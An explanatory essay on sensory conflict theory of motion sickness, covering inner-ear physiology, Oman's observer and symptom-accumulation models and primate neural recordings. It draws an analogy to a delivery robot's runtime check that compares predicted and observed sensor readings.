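# Sensory conflict as a model for detecting when an AI agent's predictions and observations diverge

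## Motion sickness and the idea of conflicting signals

Motion sickness is the pallor, cold sweating, nausea and vomiting that healthy people develop during certain kinds of real or apparent motion. Its forms include seasickness, carsickness, airsickness and space sickness. The most widely accepted explanation, sensory conflict theory, attributes it to a lasting mismatch between the motion signals the brain expects and those it receives. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in the world can similarly compare the sensor readings it predicts with those it receives, and a persistent mismatch might warn that the system has met conditions it does not understand. This analogy needs testing against both the biology and the engineering.

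The illness follows a fairly regular course. Benson's *Motion Sickness*, a chapter for military doctors, describes discomfort around the stomach, then nausea, usually with pallor and cold sweat, then vomiting. Vomiting often brings relief, but the nausea builds again if the motion continues. Most people at sea or in orbit adapt and lose their symptoms after two or three days. Benson cites a survey of 3,256 coach passengers in the United Kingdom, in which 13% felt nauseated and 1.7% vomited. Benson regards motion sickness as a normal response of a healthy body. Only the few people with no working balance organs in the inner ear are immune.

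### What each sense measures

The inner ear has two kinds of motion sensor. The semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops at right angles to one another, respond to turning of the head. According to Noba's *The Vestibular System*, an introductory textbook module, the fluid lags behind when the head turns and pushes on a gelatinous membrane. This bends the fine hairs of the receptor cells, and the nerve signal to the brain rises or falls depending on the direction of the bend. *Moving in a Moving World* (2016), a review from the University Hospital Zurich, likens the canals to gyroscopes, except that their response fades during a long turn at constant speed. According to Benson, they stop signaling the turn after about 30 seconds of steady rotation.

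The otolith organs, two in each ear, respond to linear acceleration and tilt. Both shift a layer of calcium carbonate crystals that rests on a soft membrane above the receptor cells. Gravity and acceleration move the crystals in the same way, so the otoliths give the same signal when a person tilts backward as when that person accelerates forward. The brain needs signals from the semicircular canals to tell the two apart, because only the tilt involves rotation.

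Vision registers the scene moving across the eye, which can happen because the viewer is moving or because the scene is. Someone in a stationary train who watches the neighbouring train pull out may feel their own carriage move. Body sense comes from receptors in the skin, muscles and joint capsules, which respond to forces on the body. They help indicate which way is down, but can give the same ambiguous signal as the otoliths. In an aircraft making a smooth banked turn, gravity and the acceleration of the turn combine into one force that points through the cabin floor, so neither the otoliths nor the body receptors indicate the true vertical.

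No single sense is enough to determine how the body is moving, so the brain combines signals from several and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. *Moving in a Moving World* describes this process as optimized for natural, self-propelled motion. Ships, cars and aircraft produce combinations of signals that walking and running never do.

### Why overstimulation could not explain it

The inner ear is necessary for motion sickness. People without working inner ears do not get motion sick, and Oman and Cullen (2014), in *Brainstem processing of vestibular sensory exafference*, describe a 1956 experiment in which Wang and Chinn made dogs vomit by swinging them, while dogs without inner ears did not vomit. An obvious early explanation was that motion causes sickness by overstimulating the inner ear. These findings are consistent with that explanation but do not show that strong stimulation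 is the cause, and a good deal of ordinary experience counts against it.

The strength of a motion is a poor guide to whether it causes sickness. Jumping, athletics and riding a galloping horse stimulate the inner ear heavily but don't make people sick, while small head movements during a slow turn can be highly nauseating. The frequency of the motion matters more. In the laboratory studies that Benson reviews, up-and-down oscillation at about 0.2 cycles per second caused the most sickness, and at that frequency an acceleration below 1 m/s², roughly a tenth of gravity, was enough to cause it. The effect disappears at one cycle per second, which is within the range of head movement in walking and running.

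People can also get motion sickness without moving. A wide-screen film sickens some viewers who are sitting still, though Benson notes that severe symptoms are rare in such cases. In flight simulators, experienced pilots often suffer more than trainees. Stimulation alone does not explain why flying experience would make the same simulator worse.

Sailors who have adapted to a ship can feel ill or unsteady when they return to land, even though the ground is still. Of the seamen surveyed in *Seasickness among Icelandic seamen* (2022), 85.8% had experienced this land sickness, most of them after a long period at sea or a first voyage. The condition includes sensations of rocking as well as nausea, so the figure does not measure how many felt nauseous. Land sickness usually passes within 48 hours, according to *Mal De Debarquement Syndrome* (2024).

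Drivers and passengers present the sharpest contrast because they share a vehicle and almost the same motion. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* (2025) contrasts drivers, who rarely get sick, with the 46% of passengers who do. That percentage seems to come from an online survey of 4,479 people in five countries, described in *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios* (2025). It counts anyone who had been motion sick in the previous five years, so it doesn't estimate the risk on a given trip. Drivers also watch the road while passengers read or doze, which confounds comparisons made in ordinary traffic.

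In *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?*, Rolnick and Lubow (1991) removed most of those differences. They put 22 pairs of volunteers through nauseating rotation. One member of each pair controlled the rotation and the head movements, and the other went through the same motion passively. The experimenters also matched the two groups for vision, activity and how predictable the motion was. Those in control still reported significantly fewer symptoms and a smaller drop in well-being. If motion sickness came only from too much stimulation of the inner ear, both members of a pair should have felt equally sick.

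Advance information about motion may reduce sickness even in people who can't control the motion. The 2025 experiment in *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings* simulated a spacecraft floating on waves after landing. Of the people who saw visual cues to the coming motion, 90% got through an hour without sustained moderate nausea, compared with 33% of the control group. Of those whose visual cues gave no advance information, 78% did, and the difference between 78% and 90% was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any accurate view of the motion. This matters to car makers because automation turns drivers into passengers. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (2026) cites an estimate that 6–10% of American adults riding in fully automated vehicles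 would often, usually or always feel some motion sickness.

### Claremont's proposal and the table of conflicts

The conflict theory developed slowly as an alternative to overstimulation. In 1881 Irwin remarked that a discord between what people see and what they are used to seeing could produce giddiness at sea, but he still blamed seasickness mainly on irritation of the semicircular canals and movement of the abdominal organs. *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict* (Oman, 1982) credits C. A. Claremont with first claiming that conflict was the general cause. In a 1931 article on the psychology of seasickness, Claremont attributed the condition to "unaccustomed conflict between sensations normally combined in other ways", but he offered no physiological mechanism.

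His idea explains most of the puzzling facts. A runner's eyes, inner ears and joints produce strong signals, but in combinations the runner has experienced all their life. A film shows motion without the inner-ear signals that usually accompany it. After weeks on board, the sailor is used to the ship's combinations of signals, and those on firm ground have become unfamiliar. The difference between the two members of a pair in Rolnick and Lubow's experiment is harder to explain, because the same motion should cause the same sensory conflict in both.

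In 1975 James Reason and J. J. Brand turned the idea into a classification, which Oman and Cullen reproduce. It compares the eyes with the inertial senses (the inner ear and the body receptors), and the canals with the otoliths. Within each pair, signals that normally agree can fail to match in three ways.

| | Eyes (A) and inertial senses (B) | Canals (A) and otoliths (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B contradict each other | Watching waves from a ship | Tilting the head while the body turns about another axis |
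| A comes without the expected B | Watching a wide-screen film | Floating in weightlessness |
| B comes without the expected A | Riding in a vehicle with no view outside | Rotating steadily about a horizontal axis, like meat on a spit |

When a passenger at a ship's rail stares at the waves, the eyes follow the movement of the water while the inner ear responds to the movement of the hull, and the two signals do not match. In a cinema, a shot from a banking aircraft fills the view while the seat stays level, so the viewer gets the visual signal of a turn without the inner-ear signal that would normally accompany it. The reverse happens in a cabin below deck, where the inner ear responds to the ship's roll but the eyes detect no motion because the walls move with the passenger. Benson observes that someone on deck with a good view of the horizon is less likely to be seasick than someone below,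 and that closing the eyes can help.

The categories are less distinct than the table's layout suggests. Reason and Brand classify reading in a moving vehicle as a case of inertial signals without the expected visual ones. Benson's version of the table lists it both there and under contradiction, presumably because the page jolts in front of the eyes while the outside world is out of sight. The table also gives no measure of how large a conflict is, or how much sickness a conflict of a given size should cause.

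Two of its three rows also depend on the word "expected". A missing signal can create a conflict only if experience has led the brain to expect it. Reason and Brand used this to explain the simulator puzzle. Experienced pilots have firm expectations of how an aircraft moves during a manoeuvre, and the simulator violates them, while trainees have fewer expectations to violate. In 1978, Reason replaced the comparison between senses with a comparison between actual and expected signals, and only this later version has a close counterpart in machines.

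### The same comparison in an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations, chooses an action and carries it out, so that each action affects what it observes next. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, which in many current agents is a trained neural network. For example, a small delivery robot that travels along pavements might have a forward-facing camera and a counter on each wheel that measures how fast the wheel turns. Several times a second, the policy uses the latest images and wheel counts to set the speed of the wheels. On dry paving, it commands 1 metre per second and the robot moves at that speed. When the robot reaches a patch of wet leaves, its wheels slip, turning as fast as before while the robot covers only 0.6 metres each second. A policy trained without any wheel slip may keep issuing the same command.

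A world model is a trained network that predicts an agent's next observation, or its next internal state, from its recent observations and chosen action. Engineers typically train one on recordings of the agent at work, adjusting the network to reduce the error between its forecasts and what came next. Suppose the robot's world model was trained on recordings from several weeks of dry weather. Given a command of 1 metre per second, it forecasts that the paving will move through the camera image at the corresponding rate. This forecast plays the part of the expected signal in Reason's theory. Its quality depends on the recordings, which contain no examples of wet leaves.

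A runtime check is a program that monitors the agent while it is working. One simple kind subtracts the predicted value from the observed value to get the residual. If the world model predicted a speed of 1.0 metres per second and the camera images imply 0.6, the residual is −0.4. The check issues a warning when the residual stays beyond a set limit for long enough, say more than 0.2 in either direction for two seconds, so that a single bump does not stop the robot. A tighter limit produces more false alarms but fewer missed faults.

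Whether the check finds a mismatch depends on which sensor it uses. The wheel counters read 1 metre per second before and during the slip, as predicted, because they measure wheel rotation rather than travel over the ground. A check that used only the counters would find no mismatch, just as a passenger below deck relying on sight alone would conclude that the ship was still.

Even with the camera, the agent can't tell from a residual of −0.4 alone what caused it. The wheels may be slipping. The wheels may also be gripping normally while mud on the lens spoils the camera's estimate of speed. Or the wheels and camera may both be working, and the world model's forecast is wrong because it wasn't trained on paving that looks like this. Slowing down helps in the first case, but the second requires cleaning the lens and the third requires a better world model. The residual could also stay near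 zero while the robot struggled to move, because a world model trained on slippery days might forecast the slip accurately.

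## What the brain compares with what

The delivery robot's check subtracts a predicted speed from an observed one. Researchers took almost fifty years, from Claremont's 1931 article to Reason's 1978 article, to define the conflict behind motion sickness in a similar way, and they still disagree about which signals matter. Reason replaced the comparison between senses with one between actual and expected input, and in 1998 a Dutch group narrowed this to the direction of gravity alone. These definitions count different situations as mismatches, so they make different predictions about when sickness will occur.

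### Why comparing the senses with one another is not enough

Reason later rejected the direct comparison between the senses in his and Brand's table of conflicts. In *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness*, Oman summarizes one objection, that the brain cannot simply subtract one sense's signal from another's. The organs respond at different speeds and their nerves encode motion differently, so whether two signals disagree depends on context and past experience. In a long steady turn, for example, the semicircular canals stop signaling while the eyes still see the room going past. This difference appears in every long turn, so it isn't evidence of anything unusual.

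Reason's other objection was based on adaptation. A sailor who has recovered after three days below deck still gets the same mismatched signals from the eyes and the inner ear. Reason observed that the symptoms go away although "the incongruity between the various sources of spatial information remains". If that incongruity were enough to cause sickness, the sailor would stay sick for the whole voyage. The sailor recovers because the brain's expectations have changed over the three days.

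Later experiments also count against the direct comparison. In *Roll motion stimuli* (1998), 17 volunteers judged which way was up while the visual scene rolled and their bodies tilted. Their eyes and inner ears gave conflicting information, yet only one volunteer reported motion sickness, on one occasion. *Beyond sensory conflict* (Nooij, Bockisch and colleagues, 2021) studied sickness from illusory self-motion and found that conflict between the senses did not provoke it in people who believed the motion was real. This is also a problem for a theory in which expectations come only from past experience, because it suggests that beliefs about the present situation affect expectations too.

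### From copied commands to stored experience

Reason's alternative drew on research into how the nervous system distinguishes movement of the eyes from movement of the world. The image slides across the retina in much the same way in both cases, but the viewer sees movement only when the world moves. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt studied this problem in 1950. They called sensory input that results from the animal's own movement reafference, and input with an outside cause exafference.

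Von Holst proposed that every motor command leaves an efference copy, an internal copy of the command that the brain uses to predict the sensory result. He compared this copy and the returning sensory signal to a photographic negative and its print, which cancel when one is laid over the other. After the signals cancel, only the exafference is left, which is the sensory input from external causes.

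Oman describes D. M. MacKay's 1973 objection that the world would look perfectly still only if the copy predicted the effect of each eye command to better than a tenth of a percent, which seemed unlikely. MacKay suggested instead that the brain keeps an internal map of its surroundings, treats the map as correct until enough evidence counts against it, and uses incoming signals to revise it.

A command to the neck muscles specifies muscle activity, while the semicircular canals signal rotation, so the brain must translate between them before it can subtract one from the other. In 1961 Richard Held proposed a memory, which he called correlation storage, that pairs past commands with the sensory input that accompanied each one. A new command retrieves the input that accompanied it before, and a comparator checks this against the input that arrives.

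Held developed the idea to explain how people adapt to prism glasses, which change how the view shifts when the wearer moves. He called any such systematic change a sensory rearrangement. People who put on goggles that invert or reverse their vision become disoriented, see the world swing when they turn their heads, and often feel motion sick. After several days to weeks, they move normally and the world looks normal again. In Held's scheme, this happens because recent pairings count for more than old ones.

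In his neural mismatch model, Reason kept the memory from Held's model, renamed it the neural store, and extended it to the canals and otoliths. He also proposed that the comparator's output causes motion sickness. Symptoms are worse when the mismatch within a sense is larger and when more senses are mismatched. They are milder when the person has often experienced the same combination of signals recently. Passengers do not command a ship's motion, so Reason allowed the store to keep sensory patterns with no command attached, though it might build these up more slowly. Old patterns remain in the store, which would explain why people readapt to land faster than they adapted to the sea.

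Reason's model remained a verbal description. He did not define what a stored pattern consists of, or when one ends and the next begins, so nobody could use the model to calculate the size of a mismatch. In the model, computing a mismatch also served little purpose other than causing sickness.

### Oman's observer model

Oman's 1982 model replaced the store with equations from control engineering. Engineers often have to steer a vehicle whose sensors are noisy and do not measure everything that matters. They commonly use an observer, a running mathematical model of the vehicle and its sensors. The observer estimates the vehicle's state, calculates what the sensors should read if the estimate is right, and uses the difference between the calculated and real readings to correct the estimate. Oman proposed that the brain does something equivalent for the body.

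The model begins with the body itself:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of numbers describing the state of the body and its sense organs, such as joint angles and the displacement of the fluid in the canals, and x′ is the rate at which they change. The matrix A describes how the body and sense organs behave if left alone, including under gravity. The list u contains the forces at work, and B describes their effect. Some of these forces come from the brain's motor commands, m, and others from outside, such as a wave or a shove.

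A second equation describes what reaches the brain:

a = Sx + n

The sensory input a depends on the state x through the matrix S, which specifies what each sense picks up and how strongly. The last term, n, is random noise in the senses. Most entries in S are zero, because most of the state is not sensed directly. Oman's example is a person standing with closed eyes on a platform that slides back and forth. Six numbers describe the state: the angle of the body's sway, the displacement of the canal fluid, the displacement of the otolith membrane, and the rate at which each changes. The brain receives two signals, one from the canals and one from the otoliths. In this simplified case it has no direct measurement of sway, although it needs to know the sway to keep the person upright.

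The brain therefore needs its own version of both equations. A hat marks each internal estimate, so x̂ is the estimated state and Â, B̂ and Ŝ are the brain's approximations to A, B and S. From the estimated state the brain calculates the input it should be receiving, â = Ŝx̂. The sensory conflict is the actual input minus the expected input:

c = a − â

Oman's 1982 equations and the robot's residual both subtract the expected value from the sensed one, so a positive conflict means that the senses register more motion than expected, and a negative one means less. In *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness*, Oman describes the subtraction in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of c without changing its meaning.

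The conflict then corrects the estimate:

x̂′ = Âx̂ + B̂m + Kc

The first two terms carry the estimate forward using the internal model and the current commands. The third moves it toward what the senses indicate, and the gain K determines how strongly. If K were zero, the senses would have no effect on the estimate, and if it were very large, the estimate would follow every fluctuation in the noise. Oman used the Kalman filter's method of choosing K, which gives less weight to noisier senses. Engineers also use the filter to test whether a difference is too large to be noise.

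Suppose someone sits on a swivel stool in the dark and a friend sets it turning at 50 degrees per second. The sitter has issued no command, so the expected speed is zero and the conflict starts at +50. For simplicity, assume that the canals measure speed accurately, the stool keeps its speed, and K is 2 per second. After half a second, the estimate has risen to about 32 degrees per second and the conflict has fallen to about 18. The estimate of the current motion has changed, but the internal model has not.

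Conflict in this model can become unpleasant, but it first serves to correct the brain's estimate of the body's posture. The brain sets motor commands by comparing the desired posture with the estimated one, so when a shove changes the estimate, a corrective movement follows. The model also addresses MacKay's objection, because a person perceives the estimate x̂, and the conflict only adjusts it. Some conflict is always present in daily life, since the senses are noisy and people get jostled.

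A conflict that lasts may mean that the body, the senses or the surroundings have changed, so that Â, B̂ or Ŝ no longer matches the real thing and needs revising. Oman used this mismatch to define sensory rearrangement mathematically. In weightlessness, for instance, the gravity terms in A suddenly change, and movements no longer have the results they had on Earth. The brain can discover the new relationship between movements and their results by moving the body and observing what happens, which fits Held's finding that active movement is important for adaptation. Oman thought nausea might be only a side effect of sustained conflict in circuits that exist to control movement.

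The equations also suggest why the two members of each pair in Rolnick and Lubow's rotation experiment felt differently. Someone who controls a vehicle can predict its response to their commands through the term B̂m, once B̂ includes the vehicle. A passenger issues no commands, so the same turn is an outside disturbance. The same motion can therefore produce much more conflict in the passenger than in the driver.

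Passengers can still learn to predict regular motion. Oman suggests that people who get their sea legs have added the rhythm of the waves to their internal model, and that the rhythm persists for a while after they come ashore. *Computational Model of Motion Sickness* (2021) simulates this idea with a component that learns to predict outside motion.

### A narrower conflict about which way is down

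Oman's conflict c has a component for every sensory signal. In *Motion sickness: Only one provocative conflict?*, Bles, Bos and colleagues (1998) argue that a single comparison accounts for every form of motion sickness. The brain compares the sensed vertical, which is the direction of gravity it works out from the eyes, the inner ear and the body receptors, with the subjective vertical, which is the direction it expects from previous experience.

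Bles and Wertheim present this as an extension of Oman's model in *Appropriate Use of Virtual Environments to Minimise Motion Sickness*. The conflict c still corrects the estimate of the body's motion. The extension adds two calculations of the vertical, one from the sensory input and one from the internal model, and the difference between them, d, causes sickness. Other mismatches may leave a person disoriented but not sick.

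Calculating the vertical is difficult because the otoliths respond to gravity and acceleration in the same way. In walking and running, the accelerations soon reverse, while gravity stays constant. Averaging the otolith signal over time therefore removes most of the acceleration and leaves gravity. If the head tilts, the brain can use the canals' rotation signal to turn the average by the same angle, so that the average still points down. A ship's slow heave is harder to average out than a footstep, which may partly explain why slow oscillations are so sickening.

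The two versions of the theory make different predictions for someone turning steadily about an upright axis in a lit room. *Moving in a Moving World* points out that the visual and inner-ear signals conflict in this case because they follow different time courses. But the direction of gravity relative to the head does not change, so d should stay close to zero. This rotation might therefore cause sickness if any lasting conflict between expected and actual input can do so, but it should not if only conflict about the vertical matters.

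Bles and Wertheim support the narrower version with observations from leaning buildings. About 10% of people who walked around in an environment tilted by up to 20 degrees became motion sick within 15 minutes, and turning around was especially likely to make them sick. People who stood still did not get sick, although the tilted walls still conflicted with gravity. Bles and Wertheim explain this by saying that the sensed and expected verticals converge when a person stands still and separate again when the person moves. The near absence of sickness in *Roll motion stimuli* also fits the narrower version.

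Computer models of car travel give some further support. In a simulated slalom in *Neck stabilization through sensory integration of vestibular and visual motion cues* (2023), the conflict about the vertical was 0.35 m/s² with full vision and 1.37 m/s² with none, which fits evidence that people get sicker without a view. A competing observer model unrealistically gave a slightly larger conflict with vision than without it. The subjective vertical model had also predicted sickness best in an earlier comparison by the same researchers. The result partly reflects how each model represents vision and the inner ear. For example, the subjective vertical model treats the otoliths as perfect sensors, according to *The role of vision in sensory integration models for predicting motion perception* (2024).

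Oman reports that people wearing prism goggles eventually felt sick while writing or building structures out of cans at a desk, even without head movements or any conflict involving the inner ear. This is harder to reconcile with a single conflict about gravity. Conflict about the direction of gravity may well be the best single predictor of sickness in vehicles without being the only cause. Both versions need the full comparison of actual with expected input for orientation and learning.

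### Neurons that respond to unexpected motion

For decades there was no direct evidence that the brain computes a conflict. Oman showed that an observer can reach the same estimate through a rearranged equation in which the conflict, c, never appears as a separate quantity, so good balance does not prove that such a signal exists. In 1991 the psychologists Stoffregen and Riccio dismissed every kind of conflict as an unproven abstraction. Oman's best evidence was indirect. People get motion sick, and the theory accounts for the circumstances in which they do.

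Kathleen Cullen's group at McGill University has since found more direct evidence in recordings from monkeys. The nerve fibers that run from the inner ear to the brain respond equally to active motion, which the animal produces itself, and passive motion, which something else imposes on it. But Oman and Cullen describe a class of brainstem neurons, often only one connection further in, that respond on average 70% less to active rotations than to passive ones, and 61% less for movements in a straight line. When a monkey turned its head while a turntable was rotating it, these neurons responded to the turntable's motion and not to the monkey's own.

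*The primate cerebellum selectively encodes unexpected self-motion* (Brooks and Cullen, 2013) reports the same pattern in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The researchers recorded from 41 neurons in one of its output regions. About half responded to passive motion of the head and the rest to passive motion of the body, and both groups responded roughly 70% less when the monkey made the movement itself. The researchers also unexpectedly held the head still as the monkey tried to turn it. The neck muscles pulled, but the neurons kept firing at their resting rate, so a motor command alone does not change their activity.

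The cancellation is usually incomplete. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* (2017) concludes that these neurons probably carry both the conflict signal and ordinary information about motion. It also notes that the recordings cannot show whether the neurons carry the conflict c or the correction Kc, because the two rise and fall together in these experiments.

### Relearning a turn of the head

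These results show that the brain separates expected from unexpected motion, but not how it acquires its expectations. Changing the effect of a familiar command shows how it does. Suppose a command to turn the head at 100 degrees per second normally produces that speed. Someone then attaches a load that halves every movement, so the first command of 100 produces 50. The brain still expects 100, so before any correction the conflict is 50 − 100 = −50.

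With practice, the brain learns that commands have half their former effect, so it sends a command of 200 to turn the head at 100. The head turns at 100, as expected, and the conflict is zero. If the load then disappears without warning, the same command turns the head at 200. The brain still expects 100, so the conflict is +100, even though conditions are back to normal.

Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, carried out this experiment with two monkeys. The animals turned their heads back and forth between targets 50 degrees apart while a motor resisted the movement, with a force set to halve the head's top speed at first. In one session the top speed dropped from 173 to 64 degrees per second, and by movements 46 to 50 it had recovered to 161. The experimenters then switched off the resistance for occasional single movements, and the head exceeded its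 usual top speed, reaching 281 degrees per second.

They recorded from 21 cerebellar output neurons that respond to head motion and measured each neuron's sensitivity, the change in its firing rate for each degree per second of head speed. The table lists the average sensitivities, in spikes per second for each degree per second, next to the idealized speeds from the worked example.

| Condition | Command | Actual speed | Expected speed | Conflict | Measured sensitivity |
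|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive turn | 0 | 100 | 0 | +100 | 0.35 |
| Active turn, no load | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Load just added | 100 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 0.28 |
| After about 50 movements | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Load unexpectedly removed | 200 | 200 | 100 | +100 | 0.33 |

The sensitivity is high when there is a conflict and low otherwise. It did not differ significantly from the passive level when the experimenters first applied the load or when they unexpectedly removed it. In between, it declined gradually, at about the same rate as the monkeys' speed recovered. Twenty brainstem neurons showed the same pattern. When the experimenters removed the load for good, the monkeys relearned the normal movement about 30% faster than they had learned the loaded one.

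But the neurons do not carry out Oman's subtraction exactly. With the load just added, the conflict is negative, so a neuron that encoded c with a sensitivity of 0.35 would fire 17.5 fewer spikes per second than at rest. At the measured sensitivity of 0.28 and the actual speed of 50, it would fire 14 more than at rest. Whether the head turned slower or faster than expected, the neurons responded to the whole movement as if something else had caused it. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons "do not explicitly encode the difference" between expected and actual input.

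The mechanism that Oman and Cullen describe could explain this. In their account, the brain cancels the inner-ear signal from an active movement only if the neck signals closely match what it expected. When a turntable rotates the whole animal, the neck signals still match, so the brain cancels the active part of the motion and the passive part remains. A load on the head causes a mismatch in the neck signals, and the cancellation fails for the whole movement. If the head cannot move, the neck signals also fail to match, but the inner ear detects no motion. The neurons' firing would then depend on both the actual motion and whether the prediction had failed, but would not indicate the size or direction of the error.

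Part of the prediction probably arises one step earlier, in the Purkinje cells that send signals to these output neurons. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information* (2024) reports that Purkinje cells use both sensory and motor signals to predict the sensory results of active movement.

The experiments used few animals and a simple movement, and they tested learning rather than sickness, but they show that the brain's predictor is itself learned and can change quickly. Brooks and colleagues counted movements rather than time, but 50 head turns probably take only minutes. Larger rearrangements take longer. Adapting to reversing goggles, for example, takes days to weeks. In both cases the expected signal comes to reflect recent conditions. After 50 movements the load still resisted every turn, yet the neurons responded about as weakly as they had before the experimenters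 attached it.

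## How conflict becomes nausea, and how good a warning it is

The neurons in Cullen's recordings respond to an unexpected head turn while it is happening, but nausea takes much longer. Oman and Cullen describe it as typically starting several minutes after a passive motion begins, then worsening faster and faster, usually until the person vomits. If the motion stops before then, the nausea fades gradually. Something between the conflict signal and the symptoms must therefore add up conflict over time. Oman modeled this process in a 1982 paper and revised the model in 1990.

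### Oman's symptom pathway

Each component of the conflict c can be positive or negative. Balance depends on the sign, because a person tipping to the left has to correct to the right. Nausea apparently does not. Oman notes that conflicts of opposite sign seem to cause the same kind and amount of nausea. His pathway therefore drops the sign of each component, multiplies the component by a weight, and adds the results:

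h = w₁|c₁| + w₂|c₂| + …

Here h is the total conflict at a given moment. On a rolling ship, the conflict changes sign with every roll, so a signed average over ten minutes would be close to zero. Dropping the sign prevents this, but it also stops random noise from averaging out. If sensory noise follows a normal distribution around zero, its average absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations. In daily life h is therefore always somewhat above zero.

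Oman gives the canals and otoliths the largest weights because people without working inner ears seem immune to motion sickness. He suggests that films cause sickness indirectly, because a convincing scene makes the brain expect an inner-ear signal and conflict arises when that signal does not come.

The total h then passes along a fast path and a slow path. Each is a leaky integrator, which adds up its input while steadily losing part of the total. The fast path has a time constant of about 1 minute. The slow path has a time constant of about 10 minutes and roughly five times the gain. At first, the slow path contributes most of the predicted nausea. As its output grows, it also multiplies the response of the fast path, so after a long exposure a single head movement can bring on a surge of nausea. Oman's 1982 version lacked this multiplication and failed to reproduce how quickly nausea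 rises and falls in people who are already very sick. Each path has two leaky stages in a row, which makes the predicted nausea overshoot when the motion stops, as it does in people.

The combined output of the paths, y, produces nausea only above a threshold θ:

N = (y − θ)ⁿ

Oman set the exponent n at about 2, so doubling the excess over the threshold roughly quadruples the nausea. Drugs that cause vomiting and signals from the gut act at the same threshold, so an upset stomach should make someone easier to sicken. Oman suspected that nerves carry the fast path and that a chemical messenger might carry the slow one, but he fitted the model to symptoms without knowing the physical mechanism.

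### A simplified example

A single leaky stage with a time constant of 10 minutes shows how the accumulation works. With time in minutes, it follows the equation

y′ = (h − y)/10

If y starts at zero and the conflict h is constant, the solution is y = h(1 − e^(−t/10)). Suppose nausea begins when y passes 0.5.

| Conflict h | Level of y | Start of nausea |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 | Rises toward 2 | After 2.9 minutes |
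| Steady 1 | Rises toward 1 | After 6.9 minutes |
| Steady 0.4 | Rises toward 0.4 | Never |
| 1 for one minute, then 0 | Peaks at 0.095 | Never |

With a steady conflict of 1, y reaches the threshold of 0.5 when e^(−t/10) has fallen to one half, which takes 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 minutes. A one-minute burst would have to be more than five times as strong to cause nausea before it ended. With a steady conflict of 0.4, y levels off at 0.4, where the leak balances the input, so it never reaches the threshold.

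The stored conflict also takes time to decay. If a conflict of 1 lasts for 15 minutes, y reaches 0.78, and the nausea continues for another 4.4 minutes after the motion stops. The traveller then feels well, but is still close to the threshold. If the motion starts again when y has only fallen to 0.49, the nausea returns after about 12 seconds instead of 6.9 minutes.

### Why the threshold follows the accumulation

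If the threshold came before the accumulator and blocked any conflict below 0.5, a conflict of 1 would cause slight nausea almost at once, because nothing after the accumulator would hold back a small total. Every stumble would then make people a little queasy, and nausea would start without its usual delay of several minutes.

A threshold at the input would also make weak conflict harmless in every situation. With the threshold last, weak conflict still brings a person closer to nausea. In the example, a conflict of 0.6 takes 17.9 minutes to cause nausea in someone who starts from zero, but only about 7 minutes in someone who has already spent an hour or two at 0.4. Oman argued that conflict reaches the symptom pathway all the time in daily life at levels too low to notice. Oman and Cullen cite two experiments, on how discomfort develops and how people recover from it, as support for a threshold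 at the output.

The same choice arises in a runtime check. The delivery robot's check applies its limit first, counting only the time the residual is beyond 0.2, so a lasting residual of 0.15 would never trigger it. A check that accumulated residuals before applying a limit could detect this smaller slip. The cumulative sum is one well-studied test of this kind.

### How well the pathway fits people

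Oman's time constants have held up fairly well on average. Irmak, Kotian and colleagues (2022), in *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness*, fitted versions of his model to people's sickness ratings over time. The slow time constant averaged 502 seconds and the fast one 66 seconds, close to Oman's 10 minutes and 1 minute. Both varied widely between people, with standard deviations (838 and 79 seconds) larger than the averages.

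An exponent of 0.4 fitted these ratings much better than Oman's exponent of 2. With 0.4, doubling the excess over the threshold makes the sickness only about a third worse. Part of this difference may come from the rating scales, since Oman relied on people's estimates of how strong their nausea was, while Irmak and colleagues used the Misery Scale, an 11-point scale that follows the usual order of symptoms. Irmak and colleagues also assumed that the conflict was proportional to the acceleration, so their result supports the idea that sickness accumulates with leakage but provides little evidence about whether conflict is what accumulates.

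In *A computational model of motion sickness dynamics during passive self-motion*, Allred and Clark (2024) tested the whole chain by calculating the conflict in the inner-ear signals with an observer model and feeding it into Oman's symptom pathway. They combined the components of the conflict using the normalized innovation squared, which measures conflict relative to the variation that noise would normally produce. They fitted the model to individual ratings from people who were moved forward and backward or rotated about a tilted axis. On a dataset they had not used for fitting, the model's predictions scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

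This is good evidence that observer equations and leaky accumulation together can predict the average course of sickness. But the model covers only passive motion in the dark, so it does not test film sickness or why drivers are less prone to sickness. Some caution is also needed because the journal published an earlier version by Allred and Clark in 2023 and later retracted it.

Oman proposed that the same conflict corrects perception and causes nausea, so a single model should predict both what people perceive and how sick they get. Kotian, Irmak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of vision in sensory integration models*, found no model that did. The subjective vertical model predicted sickness well, including the effect of a view outside the car, but it got the perceived tilt wrong in several standard laboratory illusions. A competing observer model reproduced all the illusions but did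 not capture how sickness depends on vision and on the frequency of the motion. The brain may use different conflicts for perception and for nausea, or the models may represent the senses too crudely.

Why some people get motion sick more easily than others remains largely unexplained. Susceptibility varies between people by several orders of magnitude, according to *The gut feeling in motion sickness* (Talsma and de Winkel, 2025). Researchers can fit Oman's model to one person's ratings, but the model doesn't explain why the fitted values differ between people. It also cannot account for habituation over days at sea. Talsma and de Winkel propose that the gut and its microbes may be the missing factor, but this is still speculative. *Digital Model for Symptom Progression of Vestibular Motion Sickness* (2024) compares four versions of the symptom stage, including Oman's, for predicting the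 course of sickness in individuals.

### Does conflict cause the sickness?

A model can predict symptoms without identifying their cause, so the claim that conflict causes nausea needs separate evidence. The oldest evidence is that people without working inner ears seem to be immune to motion sickness, although Allred and Clark's retracted paper cites some evidence that the immunity may be incomplete. Talsma and de Winkel point out that blind people can get motion sick, so vision isn't essential, but the inner ear appears to be.

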